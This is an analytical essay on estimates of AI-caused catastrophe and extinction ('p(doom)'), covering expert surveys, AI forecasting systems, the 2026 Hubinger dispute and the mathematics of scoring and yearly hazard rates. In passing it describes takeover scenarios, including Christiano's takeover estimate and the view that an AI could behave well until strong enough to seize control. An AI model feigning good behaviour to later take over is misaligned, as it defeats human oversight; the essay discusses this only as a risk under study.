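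A catastrophe that killed 10 percent of humanity would also count as one of these smaller events. So if AI causes one of the smaller events by 2050, the chance that it also causes a global catastrophe by then is about 3 percent (2 percent divided by 62 percent).

The panel's estimates allow for attempts to prevent disaster. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50 percent chance that the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. This is another reason not to compare the panel's 5 percent directly with the 70 percent from Harvard, where respondents had to assume little outside interference.

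### Two "catastrophes" that differ 800-fold

Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (July 2026) reported on a survey in which researchers at MIT and the University of Queensland asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks. The experts gave a 20 percent chance that, within five years, AI would either acquire dangerous weapons abilities or do enough damage to kill millions of people. That is 67 times the panel's 0.3 percent for a catastrophe by 2030, although the two groups answered at about the same time and considered similar periods.

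Much of the gap may come from different definitions of "catastrophic". The top level of MIT FutureTech's severity scale begins at one million deaths, whereas the panel's threshold is about 800 million. Although the headline was about millions of deaths, the top level also includes $100 billion in economic damage, the complete loss of rights and authoritarian lock-in, none of which has to involve deaths.

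The panel's answers about smaller harms are much closer to the figure in the news. Experts gave a one-in-four chance that, if such an event occurs by 2050, it will occur by 2031. A quarter of 62 percent gives about a 16 percent chance by 2031. The definitions differ, since 50 deaths are enough to meet the panel's, but both include $100 billion in damage. One person could hold all of these views consistently.

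It can also be unclear which disasters count as caused by AI. The panel was asked about catastrophes "directly caused by AI", which might or might not include one from a virus that terrorists designed with a chatbot's help. Assuming rapid AI progress, the median expert attributed 67 percent of all catastrophic risk this century to AI, compared with about 30 percent assuming slow progress. Experts who gave higher shares argued that AI is becoming so involved in every danger that it is hard to imagine a catastrophe without it. Others thought the main dangers unrelated to AI would remain serious on their own. Two people with the same expectations about wars and pandemics could therefore give different figures for AI.

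Even the Forecasting Research Institute has mislabeled an answer from its own panel. An earlier question asked panelists to predict how other people would later judge AI progress, but the institute first reported the result as the probability of the progress itself. A panelist who was certain that progress would be moderate, but expected a fifth of the judges to call it rapid, would answer 20 percent for rapid progress despite giving it no chance. According to comments on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the blogger titotal explained the error and the institute corrected its report.

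### Disagreement and personal doubt

The worried and skeptical groups that Rosenberg and colleagues brought together in 2023 defined the event identically but gave different numbers, so they disagreed about how likely it was. The AI researchers in the 2023 survey also disagreed with one another. The middle 90 percent of their answers to the first wording ranged from 0 to 70 percent.

A reader who sees only the median misses this kind of spread. In an earlier wave of the 2026 panel's survey, the median expert gave a 20 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2030. A quarter of the experts gave at least 50 percent, and another quarter gave 10 percent or less. AI solved one in September 2026, so the quarter who gave at least 50 percent were closest.

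Each person is also unsure, even if everyone agrees. A thousand experts who all gave a 50 percent chance would have no disagreement and as much doubt as possible. For a yes-or-no event, we can measure the two separately. Let pᵢ be each person's probability and p̄ the average for the group. Then:

p̄(1 − p̄) = average of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) + variance of pᵢ

The left side is the total uncertainty of someone who gives everyone equal weight. The first term on the right is the doubt that individuals have about the outcome, and the last term is their disagreement. The researchers' mean of 16.2 percent and standard deviation of 23 points give:

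0.136 = 0.083 + 0.053

Disagreement therefore makes up about 39 percent of the total. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports that, across the panel's forecasts, disagreement and personal uncertainty each account for about half. More discussion could in principle remove the disagreement, but people who agreed on a probability would still not know what was going to happen.

Some people also give a range for their own probability, as Carlsmith did when he said that his estimate moved between 1 and 10 percent. Suppose Ann thinks of extinction as the roll of a 20-sided die with one bad side. Ben is 90 percent sure that advanced AI will be easy to control and pose no danger, but thinks there is a 50 percent chance of extinction if it is hard to control. Both should answer 5 percent. If researchers then show that AI is hard to control, Ben's answer jumps to 50 percent, while Ann's stays the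 same. Ben's range shows how far his own answer could move, not how much other people disagree with him. A survey that collects only one number from each person can't distinguish him from Ann.

A narrow confidence interval around a survey's result does not mean that respondents agree. Grace and colleagues warn that the interval around their forecast of human-level AI is narrower than in the 2022 survey because the new survey was larger, not because respondents' predictions had converged.

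### A weekly forecast from four models

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, which collects forecasts from AI models instead of people. It uses the four highest-scoring eligible models on Epoch AI's index of general capability, with at most one from each model family. Every week each model runs its own web searches, reads the results, and gives probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources. The published forecast is the median of the four models' forecasts, weighted equally.

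At launch, the median forecast probability of an AI-caused catastrophe was 0.47 percent by the end of 2030, 6 percent by 2050 and 12.3 percent by 2100. The table compares the 2050 and 2100 forecasts with those of the expert panel, which had answered similar questions about three months earlier.

| Catastrophe | Expert panel | AIRO |
|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI, by 2050 | 2% | 6% |
| Caused by AI, by 2100 | 5% | 12.3% |
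| From any cause, by 2050 | 4.2% | 8.5% |
| From any cause, by 2100 | 10% | 19% |

The models' figures for AI are two to three times the experts' and close to the experts' figures if progress is rapid, 5 percent by 2050 and 10 percent by 2100. The models' estimates of the danger from advanced AI may therefore be similar to the experts', with a higher probability of rapid progress. The models' forecasts were also made later, after another summer of fast progress.

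The forecasts for 2050 ranged from 1.5 percent (Claude Opus 5) to 7.5 percent (GPT-6 Astra). Given the median, the other two models must each have forecast between 4.5 and 7.5 percent, so three models roughly agreed and one gave a much lower figure. But all four models came from two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Models from the same company are likely to share training data and methods, which makes their agreement weaker evidence than agreement among unrelated forecasters.

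AIRO also includes forecasts of smaller harms. An incident can reach its "100,000 deaths" level without killing anyone if it causes $220 billion in damage.

### The same question for 241 models

For *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), the psychologist Julian Kauk asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 survey question in its first wording. Unlike the AIRO models, they could not search the web. Kauk asked each model five times at each of its reasoning settings, which control how much it reasons before answering.

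The models' median answer was 10 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent. The standard deviation was 4.6 points, a fifth of that of human researchers. By the formula above, disagreement makes up about 2 percent of the models' total uncertainty, compared with 39 percent of the researchers'.

This agreement is poor evidence that 10 percent is right. The survey question and the published answers may have been in the models' training data, and 18 percent of the models' explanations mentioned experts, researchers, surveys or forecasters. Kauk thinks the models probably reflect an average of what people have written, shaped by how developers trained them to respond. Averages vary much less than individual opinions. The researchers' answers had a standard deviation of 23 points, but if each model had averaged the answers of 25 randomly chosen researchers,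 the standard deviation would have been 4.6 points, the same as the models' actual figure. Those averages would have centered on 16 percent rather than 10, however, so the models are not simply averaging this survey.

Two of Kauk's findings are harder to explain as repetition. More expensive models gave higher estimates, with a typical model giving about 7 percent at the cheap end and 13 percent at the expensive end. When models reasoned for longer, their best estimates hardly changed, but the upper ends of their ranges rose by a few points. Price is a rough guide to capability, so more capable models may assess the danger more accurately. But newer models, which are usually more capable, did not give higher estimates than older ones at the same price. They agreed more closely with each other, which could mean that they are converging on the truth or that they were trained on more of the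 same sources.

Kauk suggests leaving published estimates out of a model's training data and seeing whether its answer changes. For models like these, that would directly test whether they are repeating the estimates. It would not be enough for AIRO, whose models can look up human forecasts while they work. AIRO's models evidently don't just copy the expert panel, because their figures are higher, but the panel and AIRO should not be counted as two independent sources.

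### From ordinary questions to catastrophes

The case for listening to AI forecasters rests on their record with ordinary questions. In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had probably reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench, its test of forecasting skill. Parity here means that the two are statistically indistinguishable, as de Neufville (2026) explains in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. A year earlier, de Neufville had written that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters, and has since worked with an AI forecasting company.

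Newer results from the forecasting site Metaculus are similar. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, a difference easily explained by chance. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20 points. Four of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot, so the best human forecasters may remain slightly ahead.

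Forecasters can be well calibrated overall but badly calibrated on the subject that matters most. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million questions and contracts from four forecasting platforms. Crowds' probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

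AI progress appears to be hard to forecast. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) notes that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave a 5 percent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. AI solved one within months. Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated AI progress more than AI experts had, so matching superforecasters is weak evidence of skill at forecasting AI progress.

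AI models are also weak at conditional questions, which are about how likely one event is if another happens. In about late 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on these than on ordinary questions. According to Alexander, experts think the models have improved but are still behind top superforecasters. AIRO also publishes conditional forecasts. Each model's estimate of the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2030 rose by a factor of about 1.4 on the condition that AI capabilities reach the 75th percentile of that model's own forecast for March 2027. Because models are weak at conditional questions, that increase is less reliable than their ForecastBench results might suggest.

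Alexander also distinguishes conditional questions from causal ones. A catastrophe might be more likely in worlds with faster progress because speed is dangerous, or because something else, such as an arms race, causes both. Researchers at the institute are studying the difference with Freeciv, a computer strategy game. They can reload a saved game, change one thing and replay it many times.

There is also a mathematical reason why good scores on ordinary questions reveal little about rare disasters. If the true chance of an event is r and a forecaster says q, the expected Brier penalty is:

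r(1 − r) + (q − r)²

Only the second part depends on the forecast. Suppose many events each have a true chance of 6 percent, AIRO's figure for 2050, and a forecaster gives each one 2 percent, the expert panel's figure. The extra penalty is only 0.04², or 0.0016, per question. Saying 50 percent when the true chance is 70 percent adds a penalty of 0.04, which is 25 times as large. A forecaster who understates the chance of every disaster by a factor of three will therefore score only slightly worse on a test made up mostly of ordinary questions.

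Distinguishing the two forecasts would take about 560 independent questions of this kind for the expected gap in scores to be twice its standard error. Researchers could collect that many questions about rare but familiar events, such as coups and severe floods. The results would show whether AI forecasters handle small probabilities well, but not whether the models, or the people whose writing they learned from, are right about what a very powerful AI would do.

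## The 2026 dispute over "more than 10 percent within a decade"

The most widely discussed estimate of 2026 came from one man's reply on social media, not from a survey or panel that put the same question to everyone. On September 8, Jacob Coxon, who had trained models at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade", according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026).

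Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon's post had more than 150 million views within two days. Samuel Marks, another Anthropic researcher, added that senior employees tend to be more worried than junior ones. In *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, Chivers (2026) reported that Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control very soon. The radio station Gaydio reported that the British politician Darren Jones cited Hubinger in a letter calling for an international treaty on AI.

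Hubinger had also written that the risk from present models was low. He was worried about AI that improves itself until it becomes superintelligent, though GDN Online noted that he did not spell out how people would die. His figure therefore combines the chance that such an AI arrives within ten years with the chance that it then kills everyone. He gave neither number, but if he thought its arrival was 50 percent likely, he must have put the chance that it then kills everyone above 20 percent. If he thought its arrival was 90 percent likely, that chance would only have to be more than about 11 percent.

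Within eight days of the post, three articles had changed its claim. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'*, dropped the "more than", which turned a minimum into an estimate. Someone who is 95 percent sure of extinction also believes the chance is more than 10 percent. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted the post correctly but then gave the deadline as 2030, cutting ten years to about four. The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *"AI教父"辛顿：AI灾难越来越近* (2026), credited the number to Coxon.

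### What the speaker knows

The day after Hubinger's post, the BBC interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) quotes him as calling 10 percent "not unreasonable" but adding that "nobody really knows how to give a sensible estimate". 凤凰网 reported that he also said in the interview that it would be foolish to put the chance at only 1 percent.

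Those remarks are consistent if Hinton thinks we can reject some estimates without being able to defend any particular one. Someone who can't say how many sweets are in a large jar can still reject the answer "twelve". But rejecting 1 percent takes an argument about AI. Hinton's reason, that people have never dealt with a technology likely to become smarter than they are, explains why the risk is hard to estimate but doesn't show that it is high.

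In August 2026 Hinton put the chance at 10 to 20 percent and told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability "is really just making a wild guess", according to Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, objected that the number had no basis in science or research. Hinton replied that he was not predicting anything and only wanted to convey that something extremely serious could really happen, 凤凰网 reported in *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026). He said nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10 percent chance of rolling over.

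That is a fair use of a number, but it makes the number poor evidence for anyone else. If Hinton chose 10 to 20 percent because it conveys seriousness, nobody should average it with other people's sincere estimates or count it against him when forecasts are scored. Journalists did list such figures together, as Scribner did with Hinton's and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99 percent. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, appears in most of these lists at up to 25 percent, but Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) records that he gave that chance to things going "really, really badly", which could happen without human extinction.

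According to Axios, people inside an AI company can use a 10 percent p(doom) as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology. Outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety announce before takeoff that the company's next generation of aircraft had a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. An aircraft engineer, however, would have failure rates and test flights to support that estimate.

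In *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, software engineer Jake Gold (2026) argues that the number misleads because stating a probability implies both expertise and evidence. Epidemiologists in the COVID debates could study earlier outbreaks and known biological mechanisms, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI. Shendruk calls p(doom) "a hunch with a percent sign". Gold wants researchers to warn people without making up numbers.

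Both are right that Hubinger measured nothing, but people would have learned less if he had left the number out. "AI could kill all humans" is true even if the chance is one in a million, and a listener who heard only that could not tell how worried Hubinger was. The figure showed that a man who works on controlling these systems, and who sees models before the public does, does not consider the danger remote. That is worth knowing about him, but it is much weaker evidence about the actual risk. How much weaker depends on the basis for his judgment, which he did not explain.

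Gold also points out that Hubinger left college only in 2019. This complaint is less convincing, since older people don't have a record of predicting extinction either. But someone with long experience in biology or public health might better judge how hard it would be to kill everyone with a virus.

Harford asks what such forecasts are meant to achieve. Many are small talk or ways to get attention or build a reputation, and even an accurate one may not help. He retells a story about a mainframe maker whose planners carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, in millions of instructions per second. Their figures might have been perfect, but they had not thought seriously about whether people would want that power in mainframes or in laptops and game consoles. Harford suggests they should have hired a science-fiction writer. On that view, a story like *AI 2027* could be more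 useful to a planner than Hubinger's percentage, even though the story is far less likely to be true.

### No reference class, no theory, no track record

Two years earlier, the Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) had made the fullest case against these numbers in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*. They consider the ways a forecaster might convince a skeptic and reject each one.

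An insurer estimates a driver's risk from the accident records of similar drivers, a group statisticians call a reference class. Choosing the class always involves some judgment, but for car accidents the choice might change the estimate by 20 percent or so, and the estimate is still good enough to set a premium. For AI, people have proposed reference classes such as animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these helps predict whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

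A good theory can substitute for past cases. No large asteroid has struck in recorded history, but astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how frequency falls as size rises, so they can estimate how often large ones happen. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests. There is no comparable theory of how AI companies, governments and AI systems will behave.

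The remaining basis for trusting a forecast is the forecaster's own record. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that skill at one subject needn't carry over to a very different one. In their example, someone who has called many elections correctly announces, without giving evidence, that aliens will land within a year, and few people would believe it. They add that extinction forecasts take too long to check, and that scoring rules barely penalize overestimates of rare events.

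Narayanan and Kapoor also think the estimates are probably too high. People who believe AI can change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and in the AI safety community a high p(doom) can be a way to show commitment. The public interprets these numbers very differently than the people who produce them do. Lina Khan, when she chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, described herself as a techno-optimist because her p(doom) was only 15 percent. They would want a figure about a thousand times lower before calling themselves techno-optimists.

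They conclude that governments should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, though they don't object to researchers or companies forecasting extinction for their own purposes. They think governments should choose policies that help across a range of risk levels, including a negligible one, and should not restrict AI development.

Their views have since moved closer to those of people they once opposed. *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (Kapoor and colleagues, 2025), written by people from both sides, says that alignment is unsolved and that society should prevent AI from improving itself without monitoring. In November 2026 Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan published *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They call AI transformative and take seriously the possibility that it will automate AI research,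 though they don't assume that superintelligence will follow. They still expect people and organizations, more than AI's abilities, to determine how quickly it has effects. They want institutional reform and consider society's resilience the most neglected defense against AI risks. They can hold all these views without giving a probability of extinction.

### Replies

Some critics go further than Narayanan and Kapoor and deny that a one-time event can have a probability. The forum post *Understanding Subjective Probabilities* describes the usual exchange, in which Alice says something is 20 percent likely and Bob tells her she made that number up. Scott Alexander has defended Alice's position several times. His Astral Codex Ten post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues against the view that probability applies only to well-behaved cases, such as drawing balls from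 an urn, and not to questions like whether people will land on Mars before 2050 or AI will destroy humanity this century.

One of his replies is that a probability does not, and need not, describe how much information the speaker has. Someone who has tossed a coin ten thousand times and got heads on half of the tosses would sensibly give heads a 50 percent chance on the next one. The same person would sensibly give the first team a 50 percent chance in a match between two teams they have never heard of. Neither answer is dishonest, although only the first is based on data.

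That is a good answer to Gold's claim that a probability implies evidence. It also supports Gold's concern, because a listener who hears only "50 percent" can't tell whether it describes the coin or the match. Narayanan and Kapoor say they largely agree with Alexander about the principle. They object that extinction forecasts in particular have very little basis, and that governments need to justify what they do.

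Others have tried to supply the missing reference classes. Freitas-Groff collected dozens of them in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* and calculated how often the bad outcome occurred in each. The table gives some results for human extinction within 50 years of superhuman AI. The averages give more weight to the cases Freitas-Groff found more credible.

| Reference class | Average | Lowest and highest |
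|---|---|---|
| Species that died out because a much more intelligent one appeared | 6.7% | 0 to 67% |
| Inventions that once seemed threatening | 3.9% | 0.6% to 6.3% |
| Harm from AI systems so far, extrapolated to everyone's death | 0.07% | 0 to 0.1% |
| Other proposed causes of human extinction | 0.005% | 0 to 0.06% |

No invention has caused human extinction, so the second row needs a formula that gives an estimate above zero even for something that has never happened. Under the assumption Freitas-Groff used, the estimate after n threatening inventions without an extinction is 0.5 ÷ (n + 1). Someone who counts 7 such inventions in history gets about 6 percent, and someone who counts 81 gets 0.6 percent, though they disagree only about which inventions once seemed threatening.

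Freitas-Groff's starting estimates for extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. Critics of the method call it "reference-class tennis" because each side picks the class that suits it. Freitas-Groff answers that the exercise at least shows which comparison a person has to rely on to reach a high number, such as what humans did to other animals, or a low one, such as asteroids and supernovas. This helps show where two people disagree, but a range that spans a factor of more than 1,600 largely supports Narayanan and Kapoor's point about choosing a reference class by intuition.

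Distrusting every estimate does not justify a low one, which is a more serious difficulty for them. If Hubinger's 10 percent has no basis, neither does 0.01 percent. Governments can decline to state a probability, but their decisions still imply a range for it. Suppose a restriction on AI would cost $100 billion and halve the chance of a disaster that would cause $100 trillion in damage. The restriction is worth the money if the chance of the disaster without it is above 0.2 percent. A government that rejects the restriction as too expensive is acting as though the chance is lower.

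Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict other people's freedom, so they examine reasons the estimates might be too high and leave aside reasons they might be too low. This is a respectable political principle that many people would accept for other laws, but it is about who has to persuade whom and doesn't make the danger any smaller. They also go beyond the principle when they write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk of extinction. One reader commented on their essay that uncertainty applies in both directions. If nobody can estimate the risk, it is hard to be confident about what would raise it, and policies that help even when the risk is negligible should also help when it is high.

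Another reader raised a problem that affects all such estimates, including Hubinger's. Astronomers can estimate the chance of an asteroid impact if nobody intervenes, then ask how much a deflection mission would help. AI has no such baseline because the companies that build it also work to make it controllable, if only because customers want products that follow instructions. A forecaster therefore has to decide how much future safety work, regulation and luck to assume. Two people who agree about the technology could give very different numbers if only one of them expects governments to act.

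Narayanan and Kapoor conceded that if anyone's numbers deserved attention, the superforecasters' did, rather than the AI experts', because trained generalists usually forecast better than specialists. In the tournament, the superforecasters' median estimate for extinction by 2100 was 0.38 percent, and the AI experts' was 3 percent. Since then, superforecasters have predicted AI progress less accurately than the experts, and Narayanan and Kapoor think AI progress is one of the subjects where skill can be tested. This weakens their reason for preferring the lower number but doesn't show that the higher one is right.

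### How many questions would it take?

Narayanan and Kapoor claim that no practical test could catch someone who systematically overestimates small risks. They imagine two forecasters, F and G, who both know the true chance of every event they are asked about. F always states the true chance. G does too, unless it is below 1 percent, in which case G says 1 percent. If the true chances are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent, they estimate that F would need on the order of a hundred million forecasts to have a 95 percent chance of a better average score than G with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

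These numbers are so large mainly because F and G answer different questions, so most of the difference between their scores comes from luck in which questions each of them got.

Let ε be G's floor of 0.01 and p the true chance of an event. F and G disagree only when p is below ε. On such a question, G's expected extra logarithmic penalty is:

p ln(p/ε) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − ε))

Averaged over all values of p from 0 to ε, this comes to about ε/4, or 0.0025. Only one question in a hundred falls in that range, so the average gap over all questions is ε²/4, or 0.000025. Each forecaster's penalty varies from question to question with a variance of about 0.25, so the difference between two averages over N separate questions each has a variance of 0.5/N. For F to have a 95 percent chance of winning, the gap must be 1.645 times the standard error:

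N = 1.645² × 0.5 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 2 billion

Narayanan and Kapoor got a hundred million because they dropped the constants and used 1/ε⁴. The larger figure makes their point even more strongly.

Now give both forecasters the same questions. On 99 out of 100 they say the same thing and get the same score, so the luck cancels. On the others, G loses a little when the event doesn't happen and gains when it does. The variance of the difference, per question, is then only about ε²/4, which happens to equal the average gap:

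N = 1.645² × 0.000025 ÷ 0.000025² ≈ 110,000

If every question is about an event with a true chance below 1 percent, both the gap and the variance rise to ε/4:

N = 1.645² × 0.0025 ÷ 0.0025² ≈ 1,100

The same method works for the Brier score, where the average gap is ε³/3 over all questions and ε²/3 over the rare ones.

| What F and G answer | Logarithmic score | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Separate sets of questions | 2 billion | 2 trillion |
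| The same questions | 110,000 | 80,000 |
| The same questions, all with a true chance below 1 percent | 1,100 | 800 |

The Brier score looked a thousand times worse than the logarithmic score, but on shared questions it does slightly better. The figures in the last two rows are somewhat too low, because only five or six of those 1,100 events would happen and the result depends heavily on them. Still, a project with a thousand or so questions would be large, but one with a hundred million would be impossible. The organizers can't see the true chances, but they can instead collect the questions to which G gives exactly 1 percent.

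They would need fewer in an extreme case. Suppose G gives 1 percent to 300 unrelated events that are really one-in-a-million. Almost certainly, none of them will happen. If 1 percent were the right probability for each, the chance of none happening would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. So a test designed to look for a habit of exaggerating small risks can detect it, but most forecasting tournaments were not designed to do so. Such a test would not reveal a mistake about AI alone.

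### Nobody left to collect

Extinction can't be scored even with a perfect test of this kind, because a forecaster who underestimates it never has to pay. Suppose a person believes that extinction by 2036 has a chance of r, and states q. Judges can only impose the penalty if people survive, which has a chance of 1 − r. The expected penalties are:

- Brier score: (1 − r)q²
- Logarithmic score: −(1 − r) ln(1 − q)

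Both are smallest when q is zero, whatever r is. The Brier and logarithmic scores normally reward people for stating what they believe, but here someone who believes the risk is 10 percent, or 60 percent, does best by stating zero.

This undercuts one of Narayanan and Kapoor's reasons for thinking the estimates are too high. They point out that the logarithmic score imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster should lean toward the upper end of their range. That incentive exists for floods and for catastrophes that leave survivors to score the forecasts, but for extinction the score favors lower estimates. Forecasters may still lean high out of a cautious habit carried over from ordinary questions.

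Ten years without extinction wouldn't settle much either. Suppose that in 2026 you think Hubinger's side, at 10 percent, and a skeptic, at 1 percent, are equally likely to be right. The chance of people surviving to 2036 is 90 percent if Hubinger's side is right and 99 percent if the skeptic is. If people are still here in 2036, the odds would shift only to 52 to 48 in the skeptic's favor.

Harford sees some promise in the automated forecasts described earlier because they also cover smaller losses of money and life, which people can observe and which may provide evidence about larger risks. The strength of that evidence depends on whether large AI disasters resemble small ones. If an AI would behave well until it was strong enough to take over, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a good forecasting record on small disasters would be little evidence that the extinction forecasts are accurate.

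### Precision and confidence

Jerez-Fernandez and colleagues (2014), in *Show Me the Numbers*, found that people who give exact figures seem more confident than people who give round ones. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, showed that people will even accept some error in return for precision. They asked which of two estimates of US federal spending on education was better, $18 to $20 billion or $20 to $40 billion, when the true figure was $22.5 billion. Most people preferred the narrow range, though only the wide one contained the true figure. Yaniv and Foster's explanation is that listeners want an estimate to be informative as well as correct, and a very wide range is of little use to them.

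These experiments apply only partly to the dispute over Hubinger, because they compared fine estimates with coarse ones. "More than 10 percent" is very coarse, since it covers nine-tenths of the scale, and on this evidence it should have sounded tentative. The superforecasters' 0.38 percent should sound more confident, although it has two digits only because researchers took a median. Gold and Shendruk instead claim that any number sounds more authoritative than words. Narayanan and Kapoor offer a plausible reason, which is that most of the probabilities people meet, such as weather forecasts and insurance rates, do have a method behind them.

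The remedy may be to state how much confidence the number deserves. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser, in *Analytic Confidence and Political Decision-Making* (2018), distinguish the probability that a claim is true from the confidence an analyst has in that probability. Confidence, in their account, depends on how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable people's opinions range, and how much new information would be likely to change the estimate. In an experiment, each of the three had its own effect on how national security professionals judged a risky decision. Narayanan and Kapoor cite this work and say that forecasts of AI extinction do badly on the evidence and the range of opinion. They are right about both, since even the AI experts in the 2022 tournament disagreed widely.

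The likely effect of new information matters most when a decision can wait, because two dangers with the same probability today can then call for different plans. Suppose each of two dangers has a 10 percent chance of causing a loss of 100, and protection against either one costs 15. On those figures the protection isn't worth buying, because it saves only 10 on average. Nothing more can be learned about the first danger, so that decision is final. But a study due next year will show whether the chance of the second is 0 or 20 percent. If the second danger can't strike before then, it makes sense to wait for the study and buy the protection if the chance is 20 percent, since it would then save 20 on average for a cost of 15.

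Readers of Hubinger's post could not tell which kind of 10 percent he meant. He could have used two more sentences to explain how much he knew as well as how worried he was. To take an invented example, he could have said that the figure was mostly judgment, that well-informed colleagues would put the risk anywhere from 1 to 50 percent, and that a working method for aligning superintelligence would cut his estimate by more than half.

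## Stating the odds of a disaster that has no date

Hubinger's post named an event, the death of all humans, and a period, the next decade. Most statements of p(doom) leave out at least one of these. The forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* lists some of the probabilities people mean by the term: that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, that it does so within 80 to 200 years, or that people die soon after somebody builds AGI. Someone who thinks AGI is far off but would be very dangerous should give a low number for the first and a high number for the last.

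News reports put such numbers side by side anyway. Axios followed Hubinger's figure with Hinton's estimate and Elon Musk's 20 percent, and gave no time period for either. Even the Forecasting Research Institute, in its post launching AIRO, described Amodei's 25 percent as a chance of human extinction, though his estimate also covered bad outcomes short of extinction.

One person can honestly give several answers when asked for their p(doom). *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* includes three of Christiano's estimates that could each be reported as his p(doom): a 22 percent chance of an AI takeover, a 20 percent chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI, and a 46 percent chance that humanity irreversibly messes up its future in those ten years. The ten years begin when someone builds AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, so comparing his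 figures with Hubinger's first requires a forecast of when that AI will arrive.

### Cumulative probabilities and yearly rates

A cumulative probability is the chance that an event happens by a given date. It can only rise or stay level as the date moves later. A hazard rate is the chance that the event happens in the next year, given that it has not happened yet. If the hazard rate h stays the same for n years, the cumulative probability P is:

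P = 1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Solving for the annual probability gives h = 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). A 10 percent chance in a decade is 1 − 0.9^(1/10), or about 1.05 percent a year, while a 10 percent chance in a century is about 0.105 percent a year. Two people who both say "10 percent" can therefore differ about tenfold on the risk for the coming year if one means a decade and the other means a century.

If the risk stayed at 1.05 percent a year, which compounds to about 10 percent over a decade, the cumulative chance would reach 41 percent after 50 years and 65 percent after 100. But someone who gives 10 percent for the next decade needn't accept those figures, because they may think most of the danger will have passed when the decade ends.

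AIRO's September 2026 forecasts give the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by several dates, so they show how the annual risk changes over time. The forecast of 0.47 percent by the end of 2030 covers about 4.3 years, or 0.11 percent a year. The forecast of 6 percent by 2050 means that, if no catastrophe happens by the end of 2030, the chance of avoiding one from 2031 to 2050 is 0.94 ÷ 0.9953, or 94.4 percent. That is a risk of 0.29 percent a year. The same calculation with the forecast of 12.3 percent by 2100 gives 0.14 percent a year for the second half of the century.

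The table adds the approximate rates implied by the expert panel's medians.

| Yearly chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | To 2030 | 2031 to 2050 | 2051 to 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIRO | 0.11% | 0.29% | 0.14% |
| Experts, no assumption | 0.07% | 0.09% | 0.06% |
| Experts, slow AI progress | 0.02% | 0.05% | 0.02% |
| Experts, rapid AI progress | 0.22% | 0.21% | 0.11% |

An annual average obscures how unevenly AIRO's forecast spreads the risk over the period to 2030. The forecast was only 0.01 percent for the first 12 months, which leaves about 0.14 percent a year for the rest of the period.

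The rate might rise because AI that can't yet kill a tenth of humanity may be able to later. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) models this by tying the extinction hazard to economic growth. In one version, the hazard is proportional to the logarithm of consumption, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to the yearly risk. In another, the hazard approaches a ceiling, but it never falls in either version.

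The rate could fall because people learn to control the technology. A "time of perils" is a dangerous period that humanity enters and then leaves. Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* uses a simple version for engineered pandemics, with no extinction risk before a set date and a constant risk once the perils begin. The rate depends heavily on the start date. If a forecaster gives a 10 percent chance over a decade but believes the first five years are safe, the annual rate for the other five is about 2.1 percent.

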